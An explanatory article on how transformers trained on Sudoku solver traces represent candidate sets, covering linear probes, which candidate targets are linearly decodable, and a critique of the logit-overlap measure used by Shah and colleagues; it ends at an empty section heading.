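# Probing puzzle-trained transformers for candidate sets and constraint propagation

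## Sudoku deduction, solver traces and probes

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies today's language models. A fairly small one, trained on written-out Sudoku solutions, can learn to solve nearly every puzzle in a held-out test set. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, so researchers train a much simpler model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the puzzle from the activations alone, such as which digits could still go in a given empty cell. If the probe predicts well on new puzzles, the activations carry that information, though the network may not use it.

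### The puzzle and its forced moves

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9×9 grid in which some cells already hold digits, called clues. The player fills the remaining cells so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A properly made puzzle has one solution. Players call each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes a house. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) calls them "units", and *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026), which probes a Sudoku-solving transformer, calls them "substructures". Each cell lies in three houses and shares a house with 20 other cells, its peers: eight in the row, eight in the column, and four more in the box.

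Here is an easy puzzle that Norvig uses as an example. R5C6 means the cell in row 5, column 6.

```
. . 3 | . 2 . | 6 . .
9 . . | 3 . 5 | . . 1
. . 1 | 8 . 6 | 4 . .
------+-------+------
. . 8 | 1 . 2 | 9 . .
7 . . | . . . | . . 8
. . 6 | 7 . 8 | 2 . .
------+-------+------
. . 2 | 6 . 9 | 5 . .
8 . . | 2 . 3 | . . 9
. . 5 | . 1 . | 3 . .
```

Take the empty cell R5C6. Row 5 already holds 7 and 8, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. Column 6 holds 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, which leaves 1 and 4. The central box holds a 1, so only 4 survives. The digits that no peer of an empty cell already holds are its basic candidates:

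cand(r, c) = {1, …, 9} minus the digits in its row, its column and its box.

An empty cell with exactly one candidate is a naked single, and its digit is forced.

Placing that 4 removes 4 from the candidates of R9C6, at the bottom of the same column. R9C6 had only 4 and 7 as candidates, so 7 is now the only one left and the cell is a naked single too. This is constraint propagation, in which a placement removes candidates from other cells and those removals may force further placements.

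Some forced moves can't be found by looking at a single cell's candidates. In the opening grid, R1C6 has three candidates, 1, 4 and 7, but it is the only cell in the top middle box that can take a 1. Column 4 already has a 1, which rules out R1C4, and the 1s in rows 2 and 3 rule out R2C5 and R3C5. A digit that can go in only one cell of a house is called a hidden single. The hidden-single and naked-single rules often give the same digit for different reasons. Once the 4 and the 7 are in column 6, for example, 1 is the only candidate left in R1C6, which makes it a naked single.

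Norvig's program solves this puzzle with the two rules alone. On a harder puzzle, they leave 61 of the 81 cells undecided. Experienced players use dozens of other rules, many of which only eliminate candidates. The digits that remain after applying such rules are the pruned candidates.

### Solvers and the traces they write

Norvig handles the hard puzzles by adding search. The program applies the two rules until neither changes anything. If empty cells remain, it picks one with the fewest candidates, tries a digit there, and applies the rules again. A wrong guess eventually produces a contradiction, meaning a cell with no candidates left or a house where some digit can't be placed. The program then restores the grid from before the guess and tries another digit.

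Norvig's solver guesses in the cell with the fewest candidates because a guess there is more likely to be right. In his hard example, R2C3 has seven candidates, so a blind guess fails six times in seven. R7C2 has two, so a guess fails half the time, and a wrong guess leaves only one candidate. On that puzzle the search examines only 25 possibilities and guesses in only 9 of the 61 undecided cells, while propagation fills in the rest.

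Such a solver can generate training text by recording its steps. Kniazev and Fijalkow use 729 placement tokens, one for each cell-digit pair, and a few bookkeeping tokens, including [push] to open a guess and [pop] to abandon it. Their solver writes out all available naked singles first, and turns to hidden singles only when no naked single remains. When it has neither, it guesses in a cell chosen at random from those with the fewest candidates. It also randomizes the order within each group of forced moves, which keeps the model from learning a fixed sequence of cells.

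For Norvig's hard puzzle, a trace in this notation could run as follows:

```
[R1C1=4] [R1C7=8] … [R9C3=4] [clues_end]
[R6C2=4] [R8C3=3] [R8C6=1]
[push] [R8C7=9] … [pop]
[push] [R8C7=6] … [success]
```

The top line lists the clues. The next three placements are hidden singles, after which the solver's rules yield no further deductions. R8C7 has the candidates 6 and 9, so the solver guesses 9, reaches a contradiction, backtracks and places the 6. The final ellipsis stands for the remaining placements and any further guesses.

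No token in the trace lists a candidate, and nothing after [pop] restates which placements still stand. A network that predicts such traces well has to derive any information about the board it needs from the sequence of placements, which is why its activations are worth probing.

This line of work began with the finding that transformers trained on lists of Othello moves represent the state of the board in their activations. For Sudoku, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) introduced training on traces with backtracking in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*.

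In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Sudoku puzzles that a solver using seven human strategies could finish, with the placements listed in the order the solver made them. This model solved 87.18% of puzzles, while a model that had to fill the cells from top left to bottom right solved 7.2%. The solver-order training text contained no guesses or mistakes, so it offered no examples of recovering from one.

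Giannoulis and colleagues reduced the rules to the two singles and included guesses in the trace. When neither rule applies, the trace has a "rules end" token, then the number of open guesses, then the guessed placement. A "dead end" token marks a contradiction, after which the trace returns to the last guess and tries a different digit in the same cell. Because several next moves are usually correct, they also changed the training loss to count all of them as targets. The resulting network, with 42 million parameters, solved 98.9% of randomly generated puzzles. It also scored 98.9% on a large unfiltered collection, where the earlier model scored 67.16%.

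Kniazev and Fijalkow kept the architecture's main dimensions but went back to ordinary next-token prediction. After training on 2.7 million puzzles, their network solved 97.5% of 150,000 held-out grids.

### Inside the transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token that might come next. In the Sudoku network of Kniazev and Fijalkow, each token enters as a vector of 576 numbers, and eight layers then revise the vector at each position in turn. The running vector is the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, in two steps that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (leaving out a rescaling step) as

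h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

Here h is the stream before the layer, Attn is the attention module, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that acts on each position separately. Each module adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus all the outputs so far.

Attention is the only part of the Sudoku network that moves information between positions. Each layer has eight attention heads working in parallel. A head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of what it extracts from the vectors there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information as the basic function of a head. Sudoku requires this because the clues sit at separate positions,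 and the network can't combine a 7 in row 5 with a 9 in column 6 until attention brings information about both to the same position.

Each layer's MLP has 3,456 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with one stored vector per token. Each comparison gives that token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If [R5C6=4] has the highest logit, the most probable next move is a 4 in R5C6.

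### What a probe computes, and how to score it

A linear probe for a yes-or-no fact f has the form

P(f = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The vector x is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and f is a fact such as "4 is a candidate in R5C6". A linear probe has a weight vector w, with one weight for each of the 576 numbers in x, and an offset b. It computes w·x + b and converts the result into a probability that f is true. This probability exceeds one half exactly when w·x + b is positive, so the probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

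Training a probe does not change the transformer. Kniazev and Fijalkow ran their transformer on puzzles with known answers, fitted the probe parameters w and b on 5,120 of them, and tested on another 1,280. They trained separate probes after each layer. They mostly took the probe input x from the [clues_end] position, where the network has read all the clues but has not yet placed any digits. Reading the candidates of a whole grid takes 729 such probes, nine per cell.

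With so many small predictions, accuracy and exact match can give very different scores. Suppose a cell has the candidates 1, 4 and 7, and its nine probes detect 1 and 4 but miss 7. Eight of the nine answers are right, so accuracy is 89%, but exact match is zero because it requires every answer to be right. If each answer were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all nine would be right for about 91% of cells. Every empty cell would be right on only about 1% of boards with 49 empty cells, like the example puzzle.

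AUC instead measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the threshold. For example, a probe might output 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 on three boards where the digit is a candidate, and 0.25 and 0.10 on two where it is not. The positive board scores higher in all six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 1. Yet at the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe would answer "no" on every board and be wrong on three. A probe can therefore have a perfect AUC and an exact match of zero if its threshold is in the wrong place. If the third output were 0.20 instead of 0.30, one pair would be in the wrong order and the AUC would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

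### Present in the activations, or used by the network?

Even if a probe gets every candidate set right on new puzzles, that does not show that the network solves Sudoku by keeping candidate sets, as people do.

One problem is that the probe may complete the deduction itself. For example, the activations might hold only three numbers relevant to a 4 in R5C6, each equal to 1 if a 4 is already in the cell's row, column or box, respectively, and 0 if not. A probe that gives each number a weight of −1 and adds an offset of 0.5 has a positive output exactly when all three numbers are 0, meaning that 4 is a basic candidate. This probe would always be right, even though the network might never have combined the three facts.

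The model might also represent the candidate set without using it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. A probe can detect it at any depth in between, even if no later head or neuron depends on it. For reasons like this, Barez and colleagues accept probing as evidence that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

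A probe can predict a variable accurately using a direction that has little effect on the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted a linear regression probe to Llama-2-7B to predict people's birth years from the activations at their names. On the data used for fitting, it had the lowest error of the methods they compared. They then replaced the part of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the corresponding part of another person's. If the model used that direction, its guess at the first person's decade of birth should have moved toward the second person's. The guess barely moved, and the error measured against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A direction optimised for its effect on the output reduced the error to 6.4, so the activations did contain birth-year information that the model used. A probe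 with a suitable penalty on large weights reduced it to 7.1, despite predicting the birth years less accurately than the original probe.

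## Kinds of candidate set, and which are easy to decode

Probes for Sudoku can be trained on several targets that sound alike. Even "the candidates of a cell" can mean different sets, depending on how many rules a player applies. Some targets can be computed by counting digits, while others require a chain of deductions. A perfect score on the first kind is therefore much weaker evidence that the network performs deductions than a perfect score on the second.

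### The targets

The simplest target is the digit in a cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 81 probes for it, one per cell, each choosing among nine digits. Besides their 729 probes for basic candidates, they trained 243 that predict whether a given digit is present anywhere in a given house, one for each combination of the 27 houses and nine digits.

Single status is a yes-or-no property of an empty cell. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, define one flag for naked singles and separate flags for hidden singles in a row, a column and a box. They study a recurrent solver, a network that proposes a digit for every cell, then repeatedly revises the whole answer. A proposed answer allows two more probe targets. A cell is in violation if its current digit appears more than once in its row, column or box, and it is correct if its digit matches the solution.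 A wrong digit is therefore not always in violation, and a correct one can be if another cell in the same row, column or box wrongly repeats it.

The digit of the unique solution is also a possible target. It exists from the start, whether or not anyone can deduce it yet.

| Target | Example, from the easy puzzle above | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Digit in a cell | R5C1 holds a 7 | That cell |
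| Digit in a house | Row 5 holds a 7 | Nine cells |
| Basic candidate | No peer of R5C3 holds a 4 | The cell's 20 peers |
| Single status | R5C6 has only one candidate | The candidates in one cell or one house |
| Pruned candidate | A further rule removes 4 from R5C3 | The candidates in several cells, sometimes after earlier removals |
| Rule violation | A proposed answer has two 4s in row 5 | The proposed digits in one house |
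| Solution digit | R5C3 holds a 9 in the solution | The whole puzzle |

### How a naked pair separates basic from pruned candidates

Column 3 of the easy puzzle has three empty cells and lacks 4, 7 and 9. Rows 2 and 8 already have a 9, so R2C3 and R8C3 each have the basic candidates 4 and 7. Row 5 has a 7, so R5C3 has the basic candidates 4 and 9.

Two cells in one house with the same two candidates, and no others, form a naked pair, which Norvig calls "naked twins". Here 4 and 7 must fill R2C3 and R8C3 in some order, so neither digit can go anywhere else in column 3, and 4 is no longer a candidate for R5C3.

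| Cell | Basic candidates | After the naked-pair rule |
|---|---|---|
| R2C3 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |
| R5C3 | 4, 9 | 9 |
| R8C3 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |

No cell in row 5, column 3 or the left middle box holds a 4, so a probe for basic candidates should output "yes" for a 4 in R5C3, but a probe for pruned candidates should output "no". Shah and colleagues use pruned candidates because five of the seven strategies in their solver only remove candidates.

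In this column the hidden-single rule would have found the 9 anyway. On Norvig's hard puzzle, pruning achieves something that the two single rules can't. Those rules stop after three placements, with these candidates in the bottom left box:

```
{2,8,9}   {8,9}      {2,8,9}
   5      {6,7,8,9}     3
   1      {6,7,8,9}     4
```

The three cells in the top row of the box have only 2, 8 and 9 between them, so those digits must fill those cells. This naked triplet removes 8 and 9 from R8C2 and R9C2, leaving only 6 and 7 in each. Those two cells now form a naked pair in column 2, which removes 6 and 7 from R1C2. R1C2 and R1C3 were the only cells in row 1 that could take a 7, so the 7 must go in R1C3. The player has made two rounds of removals before placing a digit.

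Whether a cell is a single also depends on which candidates are counted. In the example, R1C3 is a hidden single for 7 with pruned candidates but not with basic ones. A paper that reports probe scores for "singles" needs to state which candidates it uses. Kniazev and Fijalkow define both kinds of single by basic candidates.

Pruned candidates also depend on the solver's techniques, since each added technique can shrink the sets further. One solver may use only naked pairs, while another also uses the X-wing, which *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) describes. An X-wing arises when a digit has exactly two possible cells in each of two rows, and those cells lie in the same two columns. The digit must then take one of those cells in each column, so the solver can remove it from every other cell in both columns. Simonis, in *Sudoku as a Constraint Problem*,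 treats such techniques as constraint propagation schemes.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) defines the most precise deduction as one that keeps a candidate only if some solution consistent with the current state uses it. A proper puzzle has one solution, so this deduction shrinks each cell's candidate set to one digit, which is the limit. The paper calls naked and hidden singles sound but weaker, meaning that these rules never remove a correct digit but may leave wrong ones. So as long as the solver has made no wrong guess, the basic candidates include the pruned candidates, which include the solution digit.

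### Why basic candidates are easy

We can write the board as 729 yes-or-no entries, one for each pair of cell and digit. The entry x(r, c, d) is 1 if the cell in row r and column c holds digit d, and 0 otherwise. An empty cell has nine zeros.

Adding up the nine entries for digit d in a house gives 1 if the house holds d and 0 if it doesn't, because no legal board repeats a digit in a house. For an empty cell, let N(d) be the total over its row, its column and its box. This is the number of its houses that hold d. As in the earlier example of a probe that completes the deduction itself, d is a basic candidate exactly when

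0.5 − N(d) > 0.

In the easy puzzle, R5C6 has N(4) = 0, so the result for 4 is 0.5 and 4 is a candidate. Digit 1 appears only in its box, which gives −0.5. Digit 8 appears in all three houses, which gives −2.5. (The 8 in R6C6 counts twice, because it shares both a column and a box with R5C6.)

The probe in the earlier example started from three ready-made house facts, but a linear probe doesn't need the network to work out which digits each house holds. N(d) is itself a sum of board entries, so the probe can produce every basic candidate set from activations that hold only the raw board in linear form.

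Eliminating candidates takes little computation. *What must be built in?* (2026) trains small networks on 4×4 Sudoku, where each cell has seven peers. One module learns to eliminate candidates using nine inputs: whether the cell holds the digit in question, whether it holds another digit, and whether each of the seven peers holds the digit. The module has 32 hidden units and 353 parameters, but a single weighted sum with nine weights and an offset could do the same job.

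In the 9×9 transformer, the probes look like sums over houses. If the network stores each house fact, such as "row 5 holds a 7", along its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular and equally strong, then the candidate direction for a digit in a cell is minus the sum of three house directions. For two cells that share one house, the candidate directions for the same digit would share one of their three terms, so their cosine similarity (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) should be 1/3. It should be 2/3 if the cells share two houses, and 0 if they share none. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33, 0.65 and nearly 0 at layer 6.

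The residual stream has 576 dimensions, too few to give 729 board entries independent directions but enough for 243 house facts. The house facts determine every basic candidate for an empty cell, but not which cells hold which digits. For example, moving 1s from R1C1 and R2C4 to R1C4 and R2C1 leaves the house facts unchanged, because the 1s still occupy the same two rows, columns and boxes. How easy a target is to decode therefore depends on what the network stores. A cell's digit is trivial to read from the raw board but can't be recovered from house facts alone.

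### Why singles are harder

No weighted sum of the 729 board entries can detect every hidden single, and four boards are enough to prove it. In the grid below, letters and dots mark empty cells.

```
A  8  3  | B  2  1  | 6  5  C
9  6  p2 | 3  4  5  | 8  .  1
2  5  1  | 8  q2 6  | 4  .  3
---------+----------+---------
5  4  8  | 1  3  2  | 9  .  6
p1 2  9  | 5  6  4  | 1  3  8
1  3  6  | q1 9  8  | 2  4  5
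---------+----------+---------
3  7  2  | 6  .  9  | 5  1  4
8  1  4  | 2  5  3  | .  6  .
6  9  5  | 4  1  7  | 3  8  2
```

Row 1 still needs a 7, which must go in A, B or C. A 7 at p1 rules out A because the two cells share a column, and a 7 at p2 rules out A because they share a box. A 7 at q1 or q2 likewise rules out B. In this example, two of the four marked places hold a 7 and the other two are empty.

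| Places that hold a 7 | Cells in row 1 that can take a 7 | Is 7 a hidden single in C? |
|---|---|---|
| p1 and q1 | C | Yes |
| p2 and q2 | C | Yes |
| p1 and p2 | B, C | No |
| q1 and q2 | A, C | No |

Suppose some weighted sum exceeded a threshold t on the two "yes" boards and stayed at or below t on the two "no" boards. Let k be the contribution of the digits that all four boards share, and write w(p1) for the weight on a 7 at p1, and so on. Adding the inequalities for the "yes" boards gives

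w(p1) + w(q1) + w(p2) + w(q2) + 2k > 2t.

Adding those for the "no" boards gives

w(p1) + w(p2) + w(q1) + w(q2) + 2k ≤ 2t.

The left sides are equal, so both can't be true, and no such weights exist.

This equal-sums test is an old tool in the theory of threshold functions. Tagawa (1975) states the general theorem in *Sufficient Conditions for Switching Functions to Be Threshold Ones and Their Applications*, crediting Elgot and Chow: a Boolean function is a thresholded weighted sum of its inputs exactly when no collection of inputs with output "yes" has the same total as an equally large collection of inputs with output "no".

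Each of the four boards is the solution to the easy puzzle with some digits erased, and each has only one completion. C can also take a 9 on all four, so it is never a naked single. On the two "no" boards, 7 could also go in other cells of column 9 and of the top right box, so the answer stays "no" even if the target counts hidden singles in any house.

Naked singles fail the same test. An empty cell may have peers that rule out every digit except 1, 4 and 7. It becomes a naked single for 4 if its row gains both a 1 and a 7, or if its column does, but not if the row and column both gain a 1 or both gain a 7. The two boards with the naked single together contain the same placements as the two without it. Naked pairs follow the pattern of the drawn grid, because two cells may each need to lose a third candidate before they form a pair, and each can lose it through its row or its box. Pruned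 candidates therefore can't be a weighted sum of the board in general either.

A linear probe can't detect every rule violation from the proposed digits alone, and two cells are enough to show this. Suppose a proposed row contains 3 to 9 once each, with a 1 or a 2 in each of the two remaining cells. The row breaks the rule only when those cells match, as in 1, 1 and 2, 2. The probe's scores for these two invalid rows have the same total as its scores for the two valid rows, 1, 2 and 2, 1, so it can't score both invalid rows above both valid ones.

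### What success on each target could reveal

Singles become easy once something has turned the house counts into yes-or-no candidates. Let y(cell, d) be 1 if d is a basic candidate in an empty cell, and 0 otherwise. Then 7 is a hidden single in C, within row 1, exactly when

y(C, 7) − (the sum of y(cell, 7) over the other cells in row 1) > 0.5.

For a naked single, the subtraction covers the other eight digits in the same cell. Detecting a naked single from the raw board therefore takes two rounds of summing and thresholding, compared with one for a basic candidate.

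A linear probe can do only one round. If it reads basic candidates perfectly, the network may have stored the raw board, the house facts or the candidates themselves, and the score doesn't show which. If it separates singles perfectly, even on boards like the four above, the network must have applied some nonlinear step, because the raw board and the house counts alone would not be enough. That step could be the threshold that turns counts into candidates, but the score doesn't identify it. This conclusion is weaker with a nonlinear probe, because the probe can carry out the extra round itself.

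The proof rules out perfect separation, but a linear probe could still score well on typical puzzles even if the activations don't encode candidates. Cells whose houses hold many digits are more likely to be naked singles, and the probe could count those digits with a simple sum.

Finding the solution digit can take many more rounds of deduction. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) counts these rounds with a solver that repeatedly finds all naked and hidden singles on the board and fills them in at once. If there are none, the solver fills in one correct digit and counts that as a round. On 18,000 test puzzles with 17 to 34 clues, the median was seven rounds, and no puzzle took fewer than three. Naked and hidden singles alone were enough to solve 88.5% of the puzzles. A probe for solution digits is therefore scored both on cells that can be filled in immediately from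 the clues and on cells that take many rounds, and an average score hides the difference between them.

Solution digits are hard to find even for a network trained directly on them. Davis and colleagues trained a small transformer to remove every candidate that the solution doesn't use. It runs the same four layers 16 times in each deduction step. After the main training run, its first step solved only 10.9% of a set of very hard puzzles, and the rest needed further steps and guesses.

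A network trained on solver traces can avoid most of this work. Each placement it writes becomes part of its input, so the next prediction starts from a fuller board. When the trace contains only singles and guesses, as in Kniazev and Fijalkow's training data, basic candidates are enough to find the next forced move. The traces used by Shah and colleagues omit the removals that their solver makes between placements. A network predicting the next placement sometimes has to make up for several of these missing steps, so pruned candidates are the more informative target for networks trained on such traces.

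## Candidate sets read from a model's output probabilities

A network's output is one place to look for candidate sets. A model that predicts a cell's digit scores all nine digits, and those it has ruled out should score low. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) plots these scores for a Sudoku network that was trained only on solution digits and in which each cell repeatedly exchanges messages with its peers. The figure shows the top row of one puzzle. The row's clues include a 6 and a 4, and after one step both digits have dropped out of the row's other cells. This example covers only one row, though, and Palm and colleagues built the peer relations into the network's connections.

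Shah and colleagues appear to have been the first to compare a Sudoku network's digit scores numerically with a solver's candidate sets. Their network was an ordinary transformer with no built-in peer relations, and the solver's candidate sets were pruned, which made them harder to match.

### A model trained on placements alone

The transformer has eight layers and 42 million parameters. Shah and colleagues took a public collection of puzzles and kept the 1.9 million that their seven-strategy solver could finish. They trained on 1.8 million of these and held back the rest for testing. Training ran for 4 million steps of 64 puzzles each, or about 140 passes through the data.

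Besides the two singles, the solver uses five strategies that only remove candidates: the naked pair, naked triplet, locked candidate, XY-wing and unique rectangle. In an XY-wing, for example, one cell has the candidates 1 and 2, one of its peers has 1 and 3, and another has 2 and 3. Whichever digit the first cell takes, one of those peers must be 3, so the solver can remove 3 from any cell that is a peer of both of them. The training text omits these removals and represents each placement as three tokens, for the row, the column and the digit.

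The model learns to predict all three tokens, so it learns both which cell to fill next and what to put there. With ordinary decoding, which takes the most probable token each time, it solved 87.18% of puzzles, as reported earlier. Keeping the five most probable partial solutions at each step raised this to 94.21%.

### Forcing an answer for every empty cell

The three-token format makes it easy to query the model about any cell the experimenter picks. Shah and colleagues took partly solved boards and appended the row and column tokens of an empty cell. The next token should then be a digit, and the logits rank the nine possible digits. They repeated this for every empty cell, including those the model would not have filled next.

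To turn a ranking into a set, they looked up the solver's pruned candidates for the same cell. Call this set F and its size k. The model's set M consists of the k digits with the highest logits, and the score for the cell is

overlap = |F ∩ M| / k,

where |F ∩ M| is the number of digits that the two sets share. Shah and colleagues averaged the score over all empty cells, using only puzzles that the model solved correctly.

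| Filled cells | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| 35 | 93.19% |
| 40 | 93.23% |
| 45 | 94.14% |
| 50 | 94.81% |
| 55 | 94.70% |
| 60 | 96.60% |
| 65 | 97.71% |
| 70 | 98.54% |
| 75 | 99.37% |

Shah and colleagues attribute this finding to "linear probing" in their abstract, and kept that wording in the version published at NeurIPS, but they did not train a probe. They explain in the body of the paper that they use the term in a broader sense and only read the logits. This has an advantage over the trained probes that Kniazev and Fijalkow later used, because the model itself must separate likely digits from unlikely ones, with no extra classifier that could have completed the deduction.

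### What the score gives away

The main weakness of the measure is that the solver supplies k, the number of digits still possible. The measure therefore doesn't test whether the model can determine that number, which is a large part of identifying a candidate set.

Consider a column that lacks 4, 5, 7 and 9, with these basic candidates in its four empty cells:

```
{4,7}   {4,7}   {4,5,9}   {5,9}
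```

The first two cells form a naked pair, so the solver removes 4 from the third. That cell has m = 3 basic candidates and k = 2 pruned ones, 5 and 9. Suppose a model distinguishes basic candidates from other digits but has learned nothing about naked pairs. Its top two digits are equally likely to be 5 and 9, 4 and 5, or 4 and 9. These pairs score 1, 1/2 and 1/2, an average of 2/3.

In general, such a model picks k digits at random from m, so each digit in the solver's set has a k/m chance of being picked, and the expected score is k/m. By the same reasoning, a model that ranks all nine digits at random scores k/9 on average.

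A model can also raise its score by ranking the solution digit first. That digit is always in the solver's set, so the model gets one digit right even if it has no information about the other candidates. The same kind of calculation then applies to the remaining k − 1 places.

| What determines the model's ranking | Expected overlap | With k = 2 and m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | k/9 | 22% |
| The solution digit first, then chance | (1 + (k−1)²/8) / k | 56% |
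| Basic candidates above other digits | k/m | 67% |
| The solution digit first, then the other basic candidates | (1 + (k−1)²/(m−1)) / k | 75% |
| Pruned candidates above other digits | 1 | 100% |

Chance can't explain the published scores. Shah and colleagues say that many empty cells have between two and five possible values on average, so a random ranking would score between 22% and 56%.

Knowledge of basic candidates is much harder to rule out, because k and m are often equal. The solver turns to a harder strategy only when the easier ones make no progress. As long as singles have been enough, it has had no reason to remove anything beyond the basic eliminations. Suppose that its sets matched the basic candidates in 80% of cells and that the other 20% were like the example. A model that had learned only basic candidates would then score

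0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 93.3%,

almost exactly the figure for boards with 35 filled cells. The 80% is invented, but the paper does not report the true share, so the table can't show whether the model has learned to prune. A fairer test would use only cells where k is smaller than m and compare the score with the last two rows of baselines. In the example, a model would have to beat 75%, not 22%.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the model prunes candidates. When Shah and colleagues gave the model the position of the solver's next cell, it nearly always predicted the right digit, and the solver sometimes has to remove candidates to find that digit. But this evidence covers only cells that are ready to be filled, whereas the overlap score covers the whole board.

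The rise towards 99.37% is also limited evidence that the model learned any elimination rule beyond the basic one, because the score would rise as the board fills even if it had not. Basic and pruned sets both shrink as cells are filled, which brings k/m closer to 1. A board with 75 filled cells has six empty ones, and most of their candidate sets will be very small. When k = 1, the solver's set contains only the solution digit, so the overlap is ordinary accuracy, equal to 1 if the model's top digit is right and 0 if it is wrong.

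The average is probably also higher because it includes only correctly solved puzzles. Under ordinary decoding the model fails on about one puzzle in eight, and its candidate information is most likely to be poor on those puzzles.

The share of cells with a fully correct candidate set can be lower than the average overlap of 93.19%. If every cell had two candidates left after pruning and each error replaced one of them, 13.6% of cells would have a wrong set. With three candidates per cell, 20.4% would.

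Some of these features could also make the score too low. Training rewards the model for giving the solution digit a high probability, and once it does, the order of the other eight hardly matters. A model that identifies the solution digit before the solver does could therefore rank an impossible digit second, which would lower its score.

### Using the same k for every cell

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) keeps the same number of top-scoring digits in every blank cell, so it doesn't need a solver to supply k. The paper studies a version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a small recurrent network that normally fills each cell with its highest-scoring digit. Filling cells this way solved 531 of 1,000 puzzles, and the other 469 boards were complete but broke the rules.

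A search program then tried to assemble a legal board from the top k digits in each cell. With two or three digits per cell, the search made little difference. With four, it found the solution to 754 puzzles, 223 more than before. So in each of those puzzles, the correct digit was among the top four in every blank cell, though often not the first choice. The experimenters chose k = 4 using the same 1,000 puzzles, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

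Unlike overlap, this test measures whether the correct digit stays near the top, which it usually does. But four digits per cell are not a candidate set, because a naked single would come with three digits that the rules exclude. Neither test shows that a model's scores mark the boundary between possible and impossible digits. Like AUC, overlap assesses only the ranking. Scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, for instance, fit a set of two, three or four digits equally well.

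### Cells the model had not chosen

The finding of Shah and colleagues is still informative about cells that the model was not about to fill. In the training text, a cell's row and column appear only when the solver has deduced its digit, so the model had no examples of queries about cells that the solver couldn't yet fill and no training signal for ranking their candidates. It ranked those candidates well anyway, so it must have combined information from each cell's row, column and box, and it could do this for cells all over the board.

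However, the model may work out a cell's candidates only when it is asked about that cell, since each query is a separate run in which the model first receives the cell's row and column. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model "implicitly" keeps track of candidate sets, but their result would look the same if it computed only the queried cell's set in each run. To tell the two apart, one has to read the activations before any cell has been named, as Kniazev and Fijalkow did with their probes.

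The result also does not show how the model chooses its next cell. It could compare the candidates of many cells and pick one with a single option, or it could recognise easy cells in some other way. Shah and colleagues found that the model overlooked easy cells more often when the box constraint made them easy. They suggest that this may be because the tokens give the row and column explicitly but not the box. Separate overlap scores for rows, columns and boxes could show whether the candidate sets have the same weakness, but the published average combines all three constraints.

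### A network designed to output candidates

The Lattice Deduction Transformer of Davis and colleagues has 729 outputs, one for each cell and digit. Each output is a confidence between 0 and 1 that the digit is still possible in that cell, so candidate sets don't need to be inferred from a ranking. The program removes every candidate whose confidence falls below a threshold of about 0.1. The grid of remaining candidates becomes the input to the next step, and no hidden activations carry over.

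Later steps depend on the decoded candidate sets by design. They receive no other information about the puzzle, so no intervention is needed to establish this dependence. If an experimenter restored a 4 that the network had removed from a cell, the next step would start from a grid in which that 4 was possible. This dependence does not explain how the network computes its 729 confidences.

Here the threshold matters a great deal, since one wrong removal can make the puzzle unsolvable. In training, Davis and colleagues penalised wrongly removing a candidate eight times as heavily as wrongly keeping one. This weighting inflates the confidences. If the true probability that a candidate belongs to the solution is p, a perfectly fitted network outputs

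8p / (8p + 1 − p).

An output of 0.1 then corresponds to p ≈ 0.014, so the program removes a candidate only when its chance of being correct is below about 1.4%. In a shorter training run with this weighting, the network solved 99.9% of puzzles, compared with 25.6% with equal penalties and the same threshold.

The fully trained network has 800,000 parameters and learned from 1,000 puzzles and their symmetric variants. On Sudoku-Extreme, a test set of 422,786 very hard puzzles, it solved 99.988% within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000. Over three training runs, it gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. When it failed, it nearly always ran out of rounds without giving an answer.

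This score measures how well the network and search program solve puzzles together. It doesn't show whether candidate sets emerge in networks that weren't trained to produce them, because Davis and colleagues trained the 729 outputs as candidate indicators and wrote the program that feeds them back. Neither the training text nor the loss for Shah and colleagues' transformer includes candidates, so even an imperfect match with the solver's sets is evidence about what the model learned on its own.

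Outputs labelled as candidates do not guarantee gradual elimination either. Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, studied the same kind of network on Sudoku puzzles with many clues. A single pass settled 94–96% of the blank cells on 9×9 grids and every blank cell on 6×6 grids. On the hard cases that the network failed, the first pass deleted a correct digit before any search began. The training target helps explain why elimination isn't gradual. It is the solution digit, not the candidate set a human player would have at that stage, so the loss favours going straight to the answer whenever the network can find it. On the much harder Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, the network usually can't find the answer this way.

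## Linear probes for cells, candidates, rows, columns and boxes

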